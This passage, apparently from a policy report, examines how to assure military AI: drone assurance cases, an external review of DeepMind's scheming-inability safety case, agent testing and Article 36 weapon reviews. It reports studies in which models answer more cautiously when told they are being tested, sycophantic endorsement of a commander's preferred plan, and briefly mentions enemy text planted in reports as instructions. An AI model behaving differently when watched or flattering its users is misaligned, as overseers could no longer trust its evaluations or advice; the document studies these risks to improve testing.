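1. **Prepare.** The developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They write the claims, decide what evidence would support each one, and settle how people will review and accept the case. For the drone, this is the time to set the 95% target, before anyone has seen a result that might tempt them to lower it. The developers also plan how to maintain assurance after fielding.
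2. **Establish.** The team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. It repeats this as often as necessary, adding the results to the case as evidence. If a reviewer raised the camera problem, the team would go round again with the new boundary code. The phase ends when the people responsible accept the case for the top claim.
3. **Maintain.** Acceptance lasts only while the drone stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks. The force monitors it, collects reports from operators, controls software versions and investigates incidents. It reassesses the drone at regular intervals, after major changes and when it finds a risk that nobody expected.

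Britain already requires something like the third phase. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 calls for monitoring and for continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds a gap between these duties and what contracts require. Without a contractual duty to support a retest, a supplier could charge extra or refuse.

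Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk, prescribe no assessment methods and assign no roles. They ask the system's developers to establish the criteria by which others will express confidence in the system, so developers help design the review of their own work. They acknowledge that programs will need more detail to apply the framework.

### Adding ethical claims

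Ethical requirements, like technical ones, can enter an assurance case as claims that need evidence and an argument. Porter and colleagues offer a reusable template for this, the PRAISE argument pattern. Its top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting would be ethically acceptable, which they take to mean that no one affected could reasonably object.

The main sub-claims come from four principles of medical ethics. Use of the system should benefit the people affected (beneficence), cause them no unjustified harm (non-maleficence), and respect their capacity to live by their own reasons (autonomy). The benefits, remaining risks and any limits on autonomy should be distributed fairly (justice). A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four and applies to both the system and the assurance case.

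The justice claim could change the army's decision. Suppose that in 1,000 searches on foot, patrols would lose 30 soldiers and kill one farmer by mistake. With the drone, the army would lose no soldiers, but at 0.02 false identifications per search it would attack 20 harmless vehicles, killing 20 farmers if each carried one. Total deaths would fall from 31 to 20, but the farmers' risk would rise twentyfold. An argument based on total deaths would favour the drone. Under PRAISE, the army would also have to explain why farmers should carry a risk that soldiers used to carry.

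Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary robo-taxi service, and parts of it are hard to apply to weapons. The crew of the armoured vehicle are affected but get no benefit. The army could use the law of armed conflict to define unjustified harm, and limit the other claims to civilians and its own troops, but it should write that limit into the case. Porter and colleagues also want the people affected to help build and check each case. Farmers behind enemy lines can't do this, so somebody in the army would have to argue on their behalf.

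### Whether anyone can judge a case fairly

In Britain, the risk owner has to decide whether all this evidence is good enough. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the directive behind that duty in *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936*. They found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they conclude that JSP 936 gives a foundation for governance but that the ministry needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities to apply it. Their findings come from interpreting the directive's requirements, which can show where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

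The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them look for confirmation that the system works, often because they built it or want to see it in service. The engineers who wrote the drone's boundary code, for example, would naturally try to prove that it did what they intended, and might never ask whether that intention was right. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, warn that a case can create a false sense of security, and that approval can become a formality if scrutiny is weak.

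Reviewers may also disagree. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found in discussions with interested parties that objective criteria for accepting a case are hard to set. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) takes review criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation. Some of these, such as looking for claims without evidence or evidence with no clear role, leave little room for dispute. Another, deciding whether the argument as a whole is sufficient, is much more a matter of judgment.

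For example, one reviewer of the drone might accept the 50,000 test results as independent. Another might notice that they came from 500 flights with 100 harmless vehicles each, and suspect that results within a flight were correlated. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the results would count as only about 2,400 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate would rise to nearly three per 1,000, and the limit would fall from 37 harmless vehicles to about 16. The first reviewer would approve a search of farmland with 20 harmless vehicles, and the second would refuse. Because the case lists independence as an assumption, they can see that this is where they disagree, and they could make progress by checking whether the 50 mistakes were spread across many flights or came mostly from a few.

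The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to have outsiders look for flaws in the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a civilian example. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools and memory.

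The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to one of DeepMind's premises, that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so challengers' examples need checking too. The CrowdStrike example still weakens the premise, although it does not show that Gemini could have caused such harm.

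The reviewers then developed three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against the original conclusion. In a counter-case for the drone, reviewers might argue that it will probably attack a harmless vehicle within its first 50 searches. If each search covers 20 harmless vehicles and the drone misidentifies one in 1,000, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. This argument uses the same test results as the army's case, and both claims can be true. A risk owner who saw only the 95% figure might not realise how soon to expect a mistake.

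*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that challengers apply a fixed list of guidewords to every claim, assumption and item of evidence, as engineers do when they look for hazards in a design. Applying "late" to the count of vehicles, for example, raises the possibility that the armoured vehicle has gone. The same paper proposes testing whether decision-makers understand a case by asking them what would follow if something changed. If the drone flew at 1,400 metres instead of 700, for example, it would be looking two kilometres ahead, and a risk owner who could not see why that matters would not be ready to sign.

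Reviewers could examine DeepMind's case because the company had published it. An army would probably keep the drone's case secret, so anyone challenging it would need security clearance and full access to the evidence. These challengers should not report to anyone whose career depends on fielding the drone.

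## Language models and agents in command and planning

The drone's recognition software only assigns a score to each picture it receives, but a staff officer could ask a language model almost anything, such as which square to search, whether a road will be passable by noon, or how the enemy might react to an attack. The model may answer the same question differently an hour later.

An agent built on such a model also acts on its answers. Imagine that the commander's staff use one to plan the drone's searches. It reads the night's intelligence reports, requests aerial pictures of promising places, counts the vehicles in them, checks the weather and drafts an order. This agent is harder to test than the drone for several reasons:

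- Its task is open-ended. Many different orders could be reasonable, so testers have no single right answer to compare with.
- Its output varies. The same reports may lead to a different square on a second run.
- Each step builds on earlier ones, so a wrong count of vehicles carries through to the order.
- It keeps a memory. A note from last week that the eastern road was quiet may lead it to stop requesting pictures of that road.
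- It picks its tools and sources while running, so testers cannot know in advance what it will read. An enemy could even plant text in a report that the model treats as an instruction.

### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a battle-management project it had announced in January. The project's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. That office changed its name in November, but its existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

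Two companies, Palantir and Lumbra, supply the foundations. The Maven Smart System is also built on Palantir's technology. The office's head testified to Congress that Maven and one other product helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026).

The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that it will undergo rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) noted that concerns persist about the power and governance of such agents. If agents sift 300 reports and present three options, the commander still chooses the target, but only from those three. The Pentagon's manual for operational testers has a gap on generative AI, and the announcement includes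 no test methods or pass marks that would fill it.

### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent drafts an order in 20 independent steps, each 99% reliable, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one order in five would contain a mistake. With 50 steps, the chance that all are right falls to about 61%.

In practice, the steps depend on each other, so one mistake tends to cause others. If the agent counts 12 harmless vehicles instead of 40, it may choose a square it should have rejected and then plan a route there. These later mistakes do not lower the 82%, because the order was already wrong after the first one. But they make the error more serious and harder to notice, since every later step is consistent with the wrong count.

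Mistakes also cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose the agent's steps are 99.9% reliable for nine orders out of ten and 90.9% reliable for the tenth, which is more difficult, so that the average is still 99%. The agent now gets 90% of orders right overall, rather than 82%, but only 15% of the difficult ones. A commander who knew only the average would badly overtrust the agent with difficult orders.

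If a check after each step catches 80% of the agent's mistakes and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the share of correct orders rises to 96%. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may misread the same report in the same way. If it catches only 20% of mistakes, the share rises only to 85%. A check also comes too late if the agent has already sent the order to the drone.

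If steps fail independently, each can fail only about once in 2,000 times for 99% of 20-step orders to be right. To show this, the army would need about 6,000 steps without an error. It could instead test 299 complete orders, or 5,980 steps, without an error. This takes no more testing and requires no assumption about how one step affects another, so testers should usually prefer complete runs. The difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether each order was right.

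### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

How much of existing test practice still works for agents? To find out, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026. They looked for what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and found eight assumptions in four groups. Agents weaken all eight, as the search-planning agent illustrates:

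| Group | Assumption | How the agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | Two orders to move a search by a kilometre look alike, but one takes in a village |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent selects which reports to read |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | The staff connect a new database after the tests |
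| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Small differences grow from step to step, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The memory grows daily under the same version number |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | The agent starts to favour squares that are quick to search over those most likely to hold armoured vehicles |
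| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | A weather agent and a route agent assume different take-off times |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Orders arrive faster than an officer can read them |

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running experiments. Classified programmes may already have solved some of them. The list is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a test plan than for predicting how often agents will fail.

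### Two command scenarios

Richard and colleagues apply the list to five imagined uses of agents in command. In one, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group:

1. It combines data from radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports.
2. It works out where the picture has gaps and queries the platforms most likely to fill them. If it misses a gap, the gap stays open, so the picture is only as complete as the agent's own search.
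3. It draws conclusions, perhaps that a slow contact is a fishing boat, and stores them alongside the sightings.
4. The watch changes. The new officer inherits the picture but cannot tell the sightings from the conclusions.
5. The stored conclusions affect what the agent does next. Since the software version is the same, nothing prompts a new test.

If the picture shows 60 contacts and 20 of the labels are conclusions, each 95% likely to be right, then on average one of those 20 is wrong, and the officer does not know which 20 they are. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would return the agent to the state in which it was tested, but it would remove the continuity that makes the agent useful. A better remedy is to record the source and time of each item as the agent stores it, though Richard and colleagues find that developers seldom do this.

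In another scenario, agents help to plan a campaign:

1. Commanders give a coordinating agent an objective.
2. It divides the work among three subagents, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection.
3. Each subagent returns a sound answer to its own part of the problem. But the supply plan may assume that the force moves on Tuesday, and the strike plan that it moves on Monday.
4. The coordinating agent merges the answers. The conflict exists only in the merged plan, so separate tests of the subagents could not have revealed it.
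5. As the weather and enemy positions change, the agent revises the plan without waiting for instructions, building on its earlier drafts. A second staff with the same problem could end up with a different plan, though neither staff made a mistake.

Human planners would probably have noticed the clash when the supply officer spoke to the strike officer. The coordinating agent replaces that conversation, which also served as an informal safety check.

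Testing the assembled system is the obvious answer, but the results are noisy. Richard and colleagues cite work in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of attacks when targeted alone, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

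### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the U.S. Air Force compared software with human planners in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It reported that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

In DASH 2, held in July, seven teams had two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did without it, and was about as accurate as they were. A general involved in the programme was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The general said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three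 in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. Its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

Subtle errors are a serious problem at this speed. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, checking one company's output would take more than 100 hours. Unless the software can discard its own bad solutions, officers will spend much of the time it saves checking its output.

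In September, DASH 3 used broader problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. The AI systems produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. American, British and Canadian personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the contest was uneven. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. The company with the best tool had cleaned all the data and translated the written briefings beforehand. Writing options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund judged none of the tools ready for operational use. Organisers added the weather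 by hand, so DASH 3 was a poor test of whether the tools would still make the kind of mistake seen in DASH 2.

The 97% is also the best tool's score, and luck probably raised it. If seven tools each had a true rate of 90% and each wrote 30 plans, the best of them would have a 76% chance of scoring 97% or more. That kind of luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%. The trial is good evidence that software can outplan an overloaded crew when somebody has prepared the data, but it does not show how a typical tool would handle the reports that reach a headquarters in wartime.

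### Models that know about the test

A test of a model is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) examined this with 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model played a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war, given forecasts that rated five factors as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. For each of the 32 combinations, every model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times. It did this both with and without an extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

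That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. It fell least for Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 5.4 points, and most for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from 26.8 to almost zero.

Adding the sentence also changed which factor most affected the ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the average weight on civilian victims had hardly changed.

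The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being tested from the effect of a reminder about values. It also does not show that any model was trying to deceive. Whatever the cause, an army that announces the purpose of its test may approve a model based on answers that the model will not give staff in daily use. Testers of the search-planning agent could reduce this risk by running each case with and without such cues, and by giving the agent test reports that look like the ones it handles every day.

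### Different answers to the same crisis

A model can also contradict itself when given the same prompt again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., August 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. It varied the countries and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to each model five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

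Agreement across five runs is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would meet it only 44% of the time. There was no human comparison, and experts might also give inconsistent answers. But a staff officer who asks only once may assume the model would give the same answer again.

A model that answers consistently is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in the study, with all five answers agreeing on 72% of crisis prompts, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, at 25%. Answers also varied with the country making the decision. Across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was deciding, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and it is unclear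 from the study how much was bias.

In another study from August 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. When the two sides had equal resources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3, launched in most runs regardless of language.

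In a further experiment by Touchent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when it was already winning. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English, the language it was already working in, raised the rate to 93%. When the same English prompt instead told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. This is worrying for anyone writing instructions for a model, because a line that looks harmless can greatly change the model's advice.

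In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

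GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
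| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |

Payne's deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows. Still, the table cannot establish how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike in general, because that depends on the situation, the options on offer and the wording. An army that wants to know how a model will advise its planners has to test the model with those planners' own instructions, documents and deadlines.

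### False statements and sycophancy

A *hallucination* is a false or irrelevant output that a model presents as correct. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported them in the military trial DASH 2, but Ohlund's team observed none in DASH 3. The tools in DASH 3 worked from about 20 pages of briefing material, and tying a model to a small set of verified data is a well-known way to prevent hallucinations. An agent that searches thousands of reports of uneven quality has far more chances to make errors. A plan with no hallucinations can still fail if it leaves out something important.

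*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they already seem to believe. Chupilkin cites 2024 research that found models adjusting their answers this way. That research predates the models in the crisis studies, so it shows that the risk exists but not how large it is now.

An agent's endorsement may be little evidence that a plan is sound if the agent knows the commander prefers that plan. Suppose a plan has an even chance of being sound. If the agent endorses 95% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, its endorsement raises that chance to 83%. If it still endorses 95% of sound plans but also endorses 80% of unsound ones when it knows the commander prefers them, its endorsement raises the chance only to 54%. The commander can partly avoid this problem by asking for an assessment before stating a preference.

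### What can still be assured

Broad claims, such as "this agent gives sound advice", are beyond current test methods. Richard and colleagues argue that narrower ones may be within reach as methods mature, and they propose ten:

| Group | Claims |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent has a limited role in a stated setting. Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks right. Code checks the most consequential actions before they take effect. |
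| Stability | Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation. They can trace its cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information in time to matter. |
| Composability | Tests of the whole system measure how far it departs from what tests of its parts suggested. Testers can observe what the agents pass to one another. They can trace failures to their origin and describe how errors spread. They can detect new abilities or goals that emerge from the combination. |

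Judging an agent's long sequence of steps takes so much labour that developers often give the job to a second model. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to decide which runs people should examine, not to certify the agent.

The staff planning the drone's searches could make a start with four measures.

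They could start by limiting the agent's mission. The agent might draft search orders for one type of drone in one valley, using only four named sources, and have no means of sending the orders. These limits give it a narrow operational design domain from which testers can sample situations. The supplier's own restrictions may narrow the mission further.

Next, engineers could add constraints in ordinary code. One rule might block any order for a square with more than 30 harmless vehicles, and another might block any order that covers land marked as ploughed on the map. These rules apply regardless of how the agent arrived at its order. The first rule can fail if the agent miscounts the vehicles, so the count should come from a separate source.

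The testers could then measure how much the agent varies by giving it the same reports 50 times, with the same model, tools and starting memory. If it chose the same square in 46 runs, the 95% range for the true rate at which it chooses that square would be about 81% to 98%. If it chose that square in only 40 of 50 runs a month later, the difference could still be chance, but a fall to 35 would be hard to explain by chance. The testers should repeat this with several mornings' reports, because an agent that is consistent on clear reports may be erratic on confusing ones.

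Finally, any approval based on this evidence should expire, perhaps after three months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the staff connect a new source, or the agent's choices drift outside the measured range. To detect drift, engineers could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, with its original memory, and give it and the live agent the same sample of each week's reports. If their choices increasingly differ, the live agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. Nobody has yet established how much disagreement should trigger a new test, and the Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to do so.

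None of the ten claims concerns the last of the eight assumptions, that a person can supervise the agent. Richard and colleagues did not assess it, partly because doing so requires experiments with human operators. Assessing it also depends on the measurements of stability, since judging whether an officer relies on an agent too much requires knowing how the agent normally performs. Until someone does that work, the promise that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision" in Agent Network rests on their presence, without evidence that they can catch a bad option in the seconds available.

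## Lawful performance and weapon reviews

Suppose an officer approves an agent's search order and the drone then hits a school bus. Investigators would have to determine separately whether anyone could lawfully use such a drone at all, whether this attack was lawful, and whether the drone performed as the lawyers who reviewed it had assumed.

Whether a weapon is lawful, whether it performs as tested, and whether a particular attack is lawful are separate questions. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a war crime. A drone can perform exactly as it did in tests and still be part of an unlawful attack if the commander sent it over a column of refugees. An attack may also be lawful even though the drone made a terrible mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law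 professor and former U.S. State Department adviser, explains that the law of armed conflict does not make combatants strictly liable for harm to civilians. It requires them to decide reasonably and in good faith, based on the information they had or should have had at the time.

### What Article 36 requires

The main treaty rule on weapon reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not. The article does not specify how to conduct a review. States do not have to publish their findings, so outsiders rarely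 see a review.

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol. Its lawyers check whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, whether its intended use would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding, in addition to the policy review by senior officials. Distinction and proportionality bind the United States anyway, as Trumbull notes, because they are customary law, meaning rules that states follow in the belief that the law requires it. The review procedure, however, is American policy, which the government can change at will.

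For the drone, a review might go like this:

1. The lawyers look for a treaty that bans this type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They find none.
2. They ask whether the warhead would cause unnecessary suffering. An ordinary anti-armour warhead would not.
3. They ask whether crews can direct the drone at military objectives and limit its effects. For this they need the test results, because the answer depends on the software's mistakes.
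4. They write down the conditions on which their answer depends.

No rule sets the error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, and unguided artillery shells that often miss by 100 metres are lawful. If the drone misidentifies one harmless vehicle in 1,000, the lawyers could reasonably accept searches over farmland but rule out searches over the crowded road from the besieged town. A report that said only "lawful" would omit these limits, which are the most useful part of their work.

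Reviewers have to judge a weapon only in the circumstances in which the state intends to use it. Boothby argues in his article for the Lieber Institute that tests of AI must therefore reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data the system will receive, and the tasks people will give it. Testers can do much of this for the drone, but they can hardly do it for the staff's planning agent, because the agent chooses its own sources. Limiting the review to intended use also gives a project team a reason to describe that use narrowly. If the file lists only "dry open country", the lawyers need not ask what the drone would do in a town, even if everybody expects the next battle to be in one.

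### Why decision-support systems may escape review

Software that ranks targets for an officer is not obviously a weapon, means or method of warfare, so a state can argue that Article 36 does not cover it. Yet its errors may do as much harm as a weapon's. Suppose a program proposes 300 targets a day and 30 of them are wrong. If tired officers catch a third of the mistakes, the force attacks 20 wrong targets a day, using software that no lawyer had to examine. Boothby writes as though states will review decision-support systems along with autonomous ones. Such reviews would be sensible, but it is not yet clear that the law requires them.

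The UN's group of government experts may have changed this, perhaps by accident. In its final report of September 2026, the group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari examines the new wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fall outside the old definition, because the battery can fire without it, but its status under the new one is less clear. Networked sensors and analysis software might count as parts of a weapon simply because they can supply data for an autonomous weapon's attack, and states might then have to review them under Article 36. The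 group's chair told delegates that the two versions mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

On this reading, the planning agent could count as part of an autonomous weapon if it sent its search orders straight to a drone in the mode without a radio link, but probably would not if it printed the same orders for an officer to approve. This is odd, because a unit could switch between the two arrangements in an afternoon. An army could avoid the argument by reviewing any software whose output affects which targets its forces attack, though it would need a sensible cut-off to exclude software with only a remote effect, such as a weather station's.

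### What a commander may assume

Commanders cannot repeat 50,000 tests in a tent. On the traditional view, which Boothby sets out, they do not have to, because a state should not acquire unlawful weapons in the first place. The argument runs:

1. The state reviewed the drone before issuing it and found that its forces could use it lawfully.
2. The review, or a document such as the concept of use, set the limits within which that finding holds.
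3. The commander will stay within those limits.
4. So the commander may assume that the drone is a lawful weapon for this use.

Boothby extends this assumption to systems that nobody can fully explain, whether they attack targets themselves or advise people. The state has to decide whether a system is explainable enough, and the commander may rely on that decision. This division of labour is fair if the state had the time, data and engineers to make the decision, but it may have lacked any of these.

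Software updates can undermine a weapon review's finding. The lawyers may have reviewed version 4.2 of a drone's software, while the drone on the launcher runs version 4.5. Suppose that each monthly update has an independent 5% chance of introducing a fault that would have changed the lawyers' opinion, and that nobody tests for such faults. After a year, the chance that at least one update has introduced such a fault is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. If the review names the version it covered, a commander can compare that with the version installed. If the two differ, the commander needs confirmation that the original finding still applies.

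**Changed surroundings** can make the limits out of date. If a refugee camp now stands in a former field, the commander can see it on a new map and ask for the further legal advice that Boothby says a change in use requires. A change in the data is harder to see. For example, lawyers might have reviewed the planning agent with only the army's own reports as input, but it now also reads reports from an ally whose clerks record some tractors as "tracked vehicles". The commander may have obeyed every written limit without knowing that the system is doing something the lawyers never considered.

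**Opaque reasoning** weakens the finding. The lawyers could not follow how the software reaches its answers, so they relied on the testers. In Boothby's view, testers need a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, but nobody can be sure of having one. The drone's testers, for example, had never thought of mud. Boothby also wants testers to check that a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. This would help with a hacked or damaged drone, but a drone that misidentifies a tractor as a tank is working as designed, so it would give no warning.

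The assumption is best understood as a starting point that evidence can overturn. A commander can reasonably rely on it after staying within the limits and hearing of no problems, but not if the drone attacked a tractor yesterday. Even if the paperwork is unchanged, what the commander now knows is legally relevant. If headquarters had reports from another brigade of similar attacks and did not pass them on, a commander who was unaware of them may have acted reasonably even though the state failed in its own duties.

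### The duties that remain in each attack

Even a good weapon review does not establish that a particular attack is lawful. Before each launch, the commander must still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to the current facts. The people in charge must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Nobody can call it off when the drone flies without a communications link, so the commander's judgement before launch has to remain sound for the whole flight.

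A judgment that an attack is lawful may not hold for long. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches for tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles. It might find a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, or find the same tank an hour later on a city street. The commander cannot weigh the harm to civilians without some idea of where and when the weapon will strike. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed legal limits on how long, over what area and on what scale forces may use such weapons.

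Trumbull also considers a hypothetical drone much like the one in this example. It identifies 99% of armoured vehicles, but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If ten school buses were driving around the search area, the chance of it misidentifying at least one would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Trumbull argues that a commander could still use the drone lawfully by taking precautions. The drone could fly at night, when buses are usually empty and parked at schools, and its operators could program it not to fly within 500 feet of a school. In towns, they could fit a smaller warhead. If nine of the ten buses were at schools and the precautions kept them safe, the chance of misidentifying the remaining bus would be 10%, and it would probably have no children in it.

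A weapon with a serious flaw can be lawful in settings where the flaw does little harm, but there must also be evidence that the precautions work. As with the edge of the search square, the code should check the vehicle's position and not just the drone's, because a drone 500 feet from a school could still hit a bus in the car park. If the testers measured the one-in-ten rate only in daylight, nobody knows the rate at night. In a war, buses may also be on the road at night because families are using the darkness to escape. Hitting an empty bus is still a mistake, because the bus is a civilian object, so flying at night is more likely to reduce the deaths from each mistake than the number of mistakes.

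### Which legal rules testers can score

A developer would like the law as a list of requirements, each with a test and a pass mark. Some rules can be partly translated in this way:

| Legal question | What testers can measure | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this vehicle a tank? | How often the software finds tanks and misidentifies other vehicles | Whether conditions today resemble the tests |
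| Is this bridge a military objective? | Whether the software recognises a bridge | Whether the enemy is using it, and whether destroying it now would bring a definite military advantage |
| Is the crew surrendering? | How often the software notices staged signs, such as a white flag | Whether an unfamiliar gesture means surrender |
| Are the precautions sufficient? | Whether the drone obeys its boundary and deadline, and how quickly an operator can stop it | Whether a safer option was feasible |
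| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | How accurately the software counts people nearby, and how far fragments travel | What the attack is worth, and whether that justifies the harm |

A tank is a military object by nature, while a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. A camera can show what an object is much more easily than what someone is using it for.

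Proportionality is even harder to test. A drone might film a tank with two civilians standing 20 metres away. The tank may have broken down far behind the front and its crew may have left, or it may be about to fire on a bridge that 300 retreating soldiers have to cross. Many commanders would refuse to attack in the first case and order the attack in the second, yet the drone's pictures could be identical. No set of labelled pictures can test for the right answer, because it depends on facts the pictures don't show.

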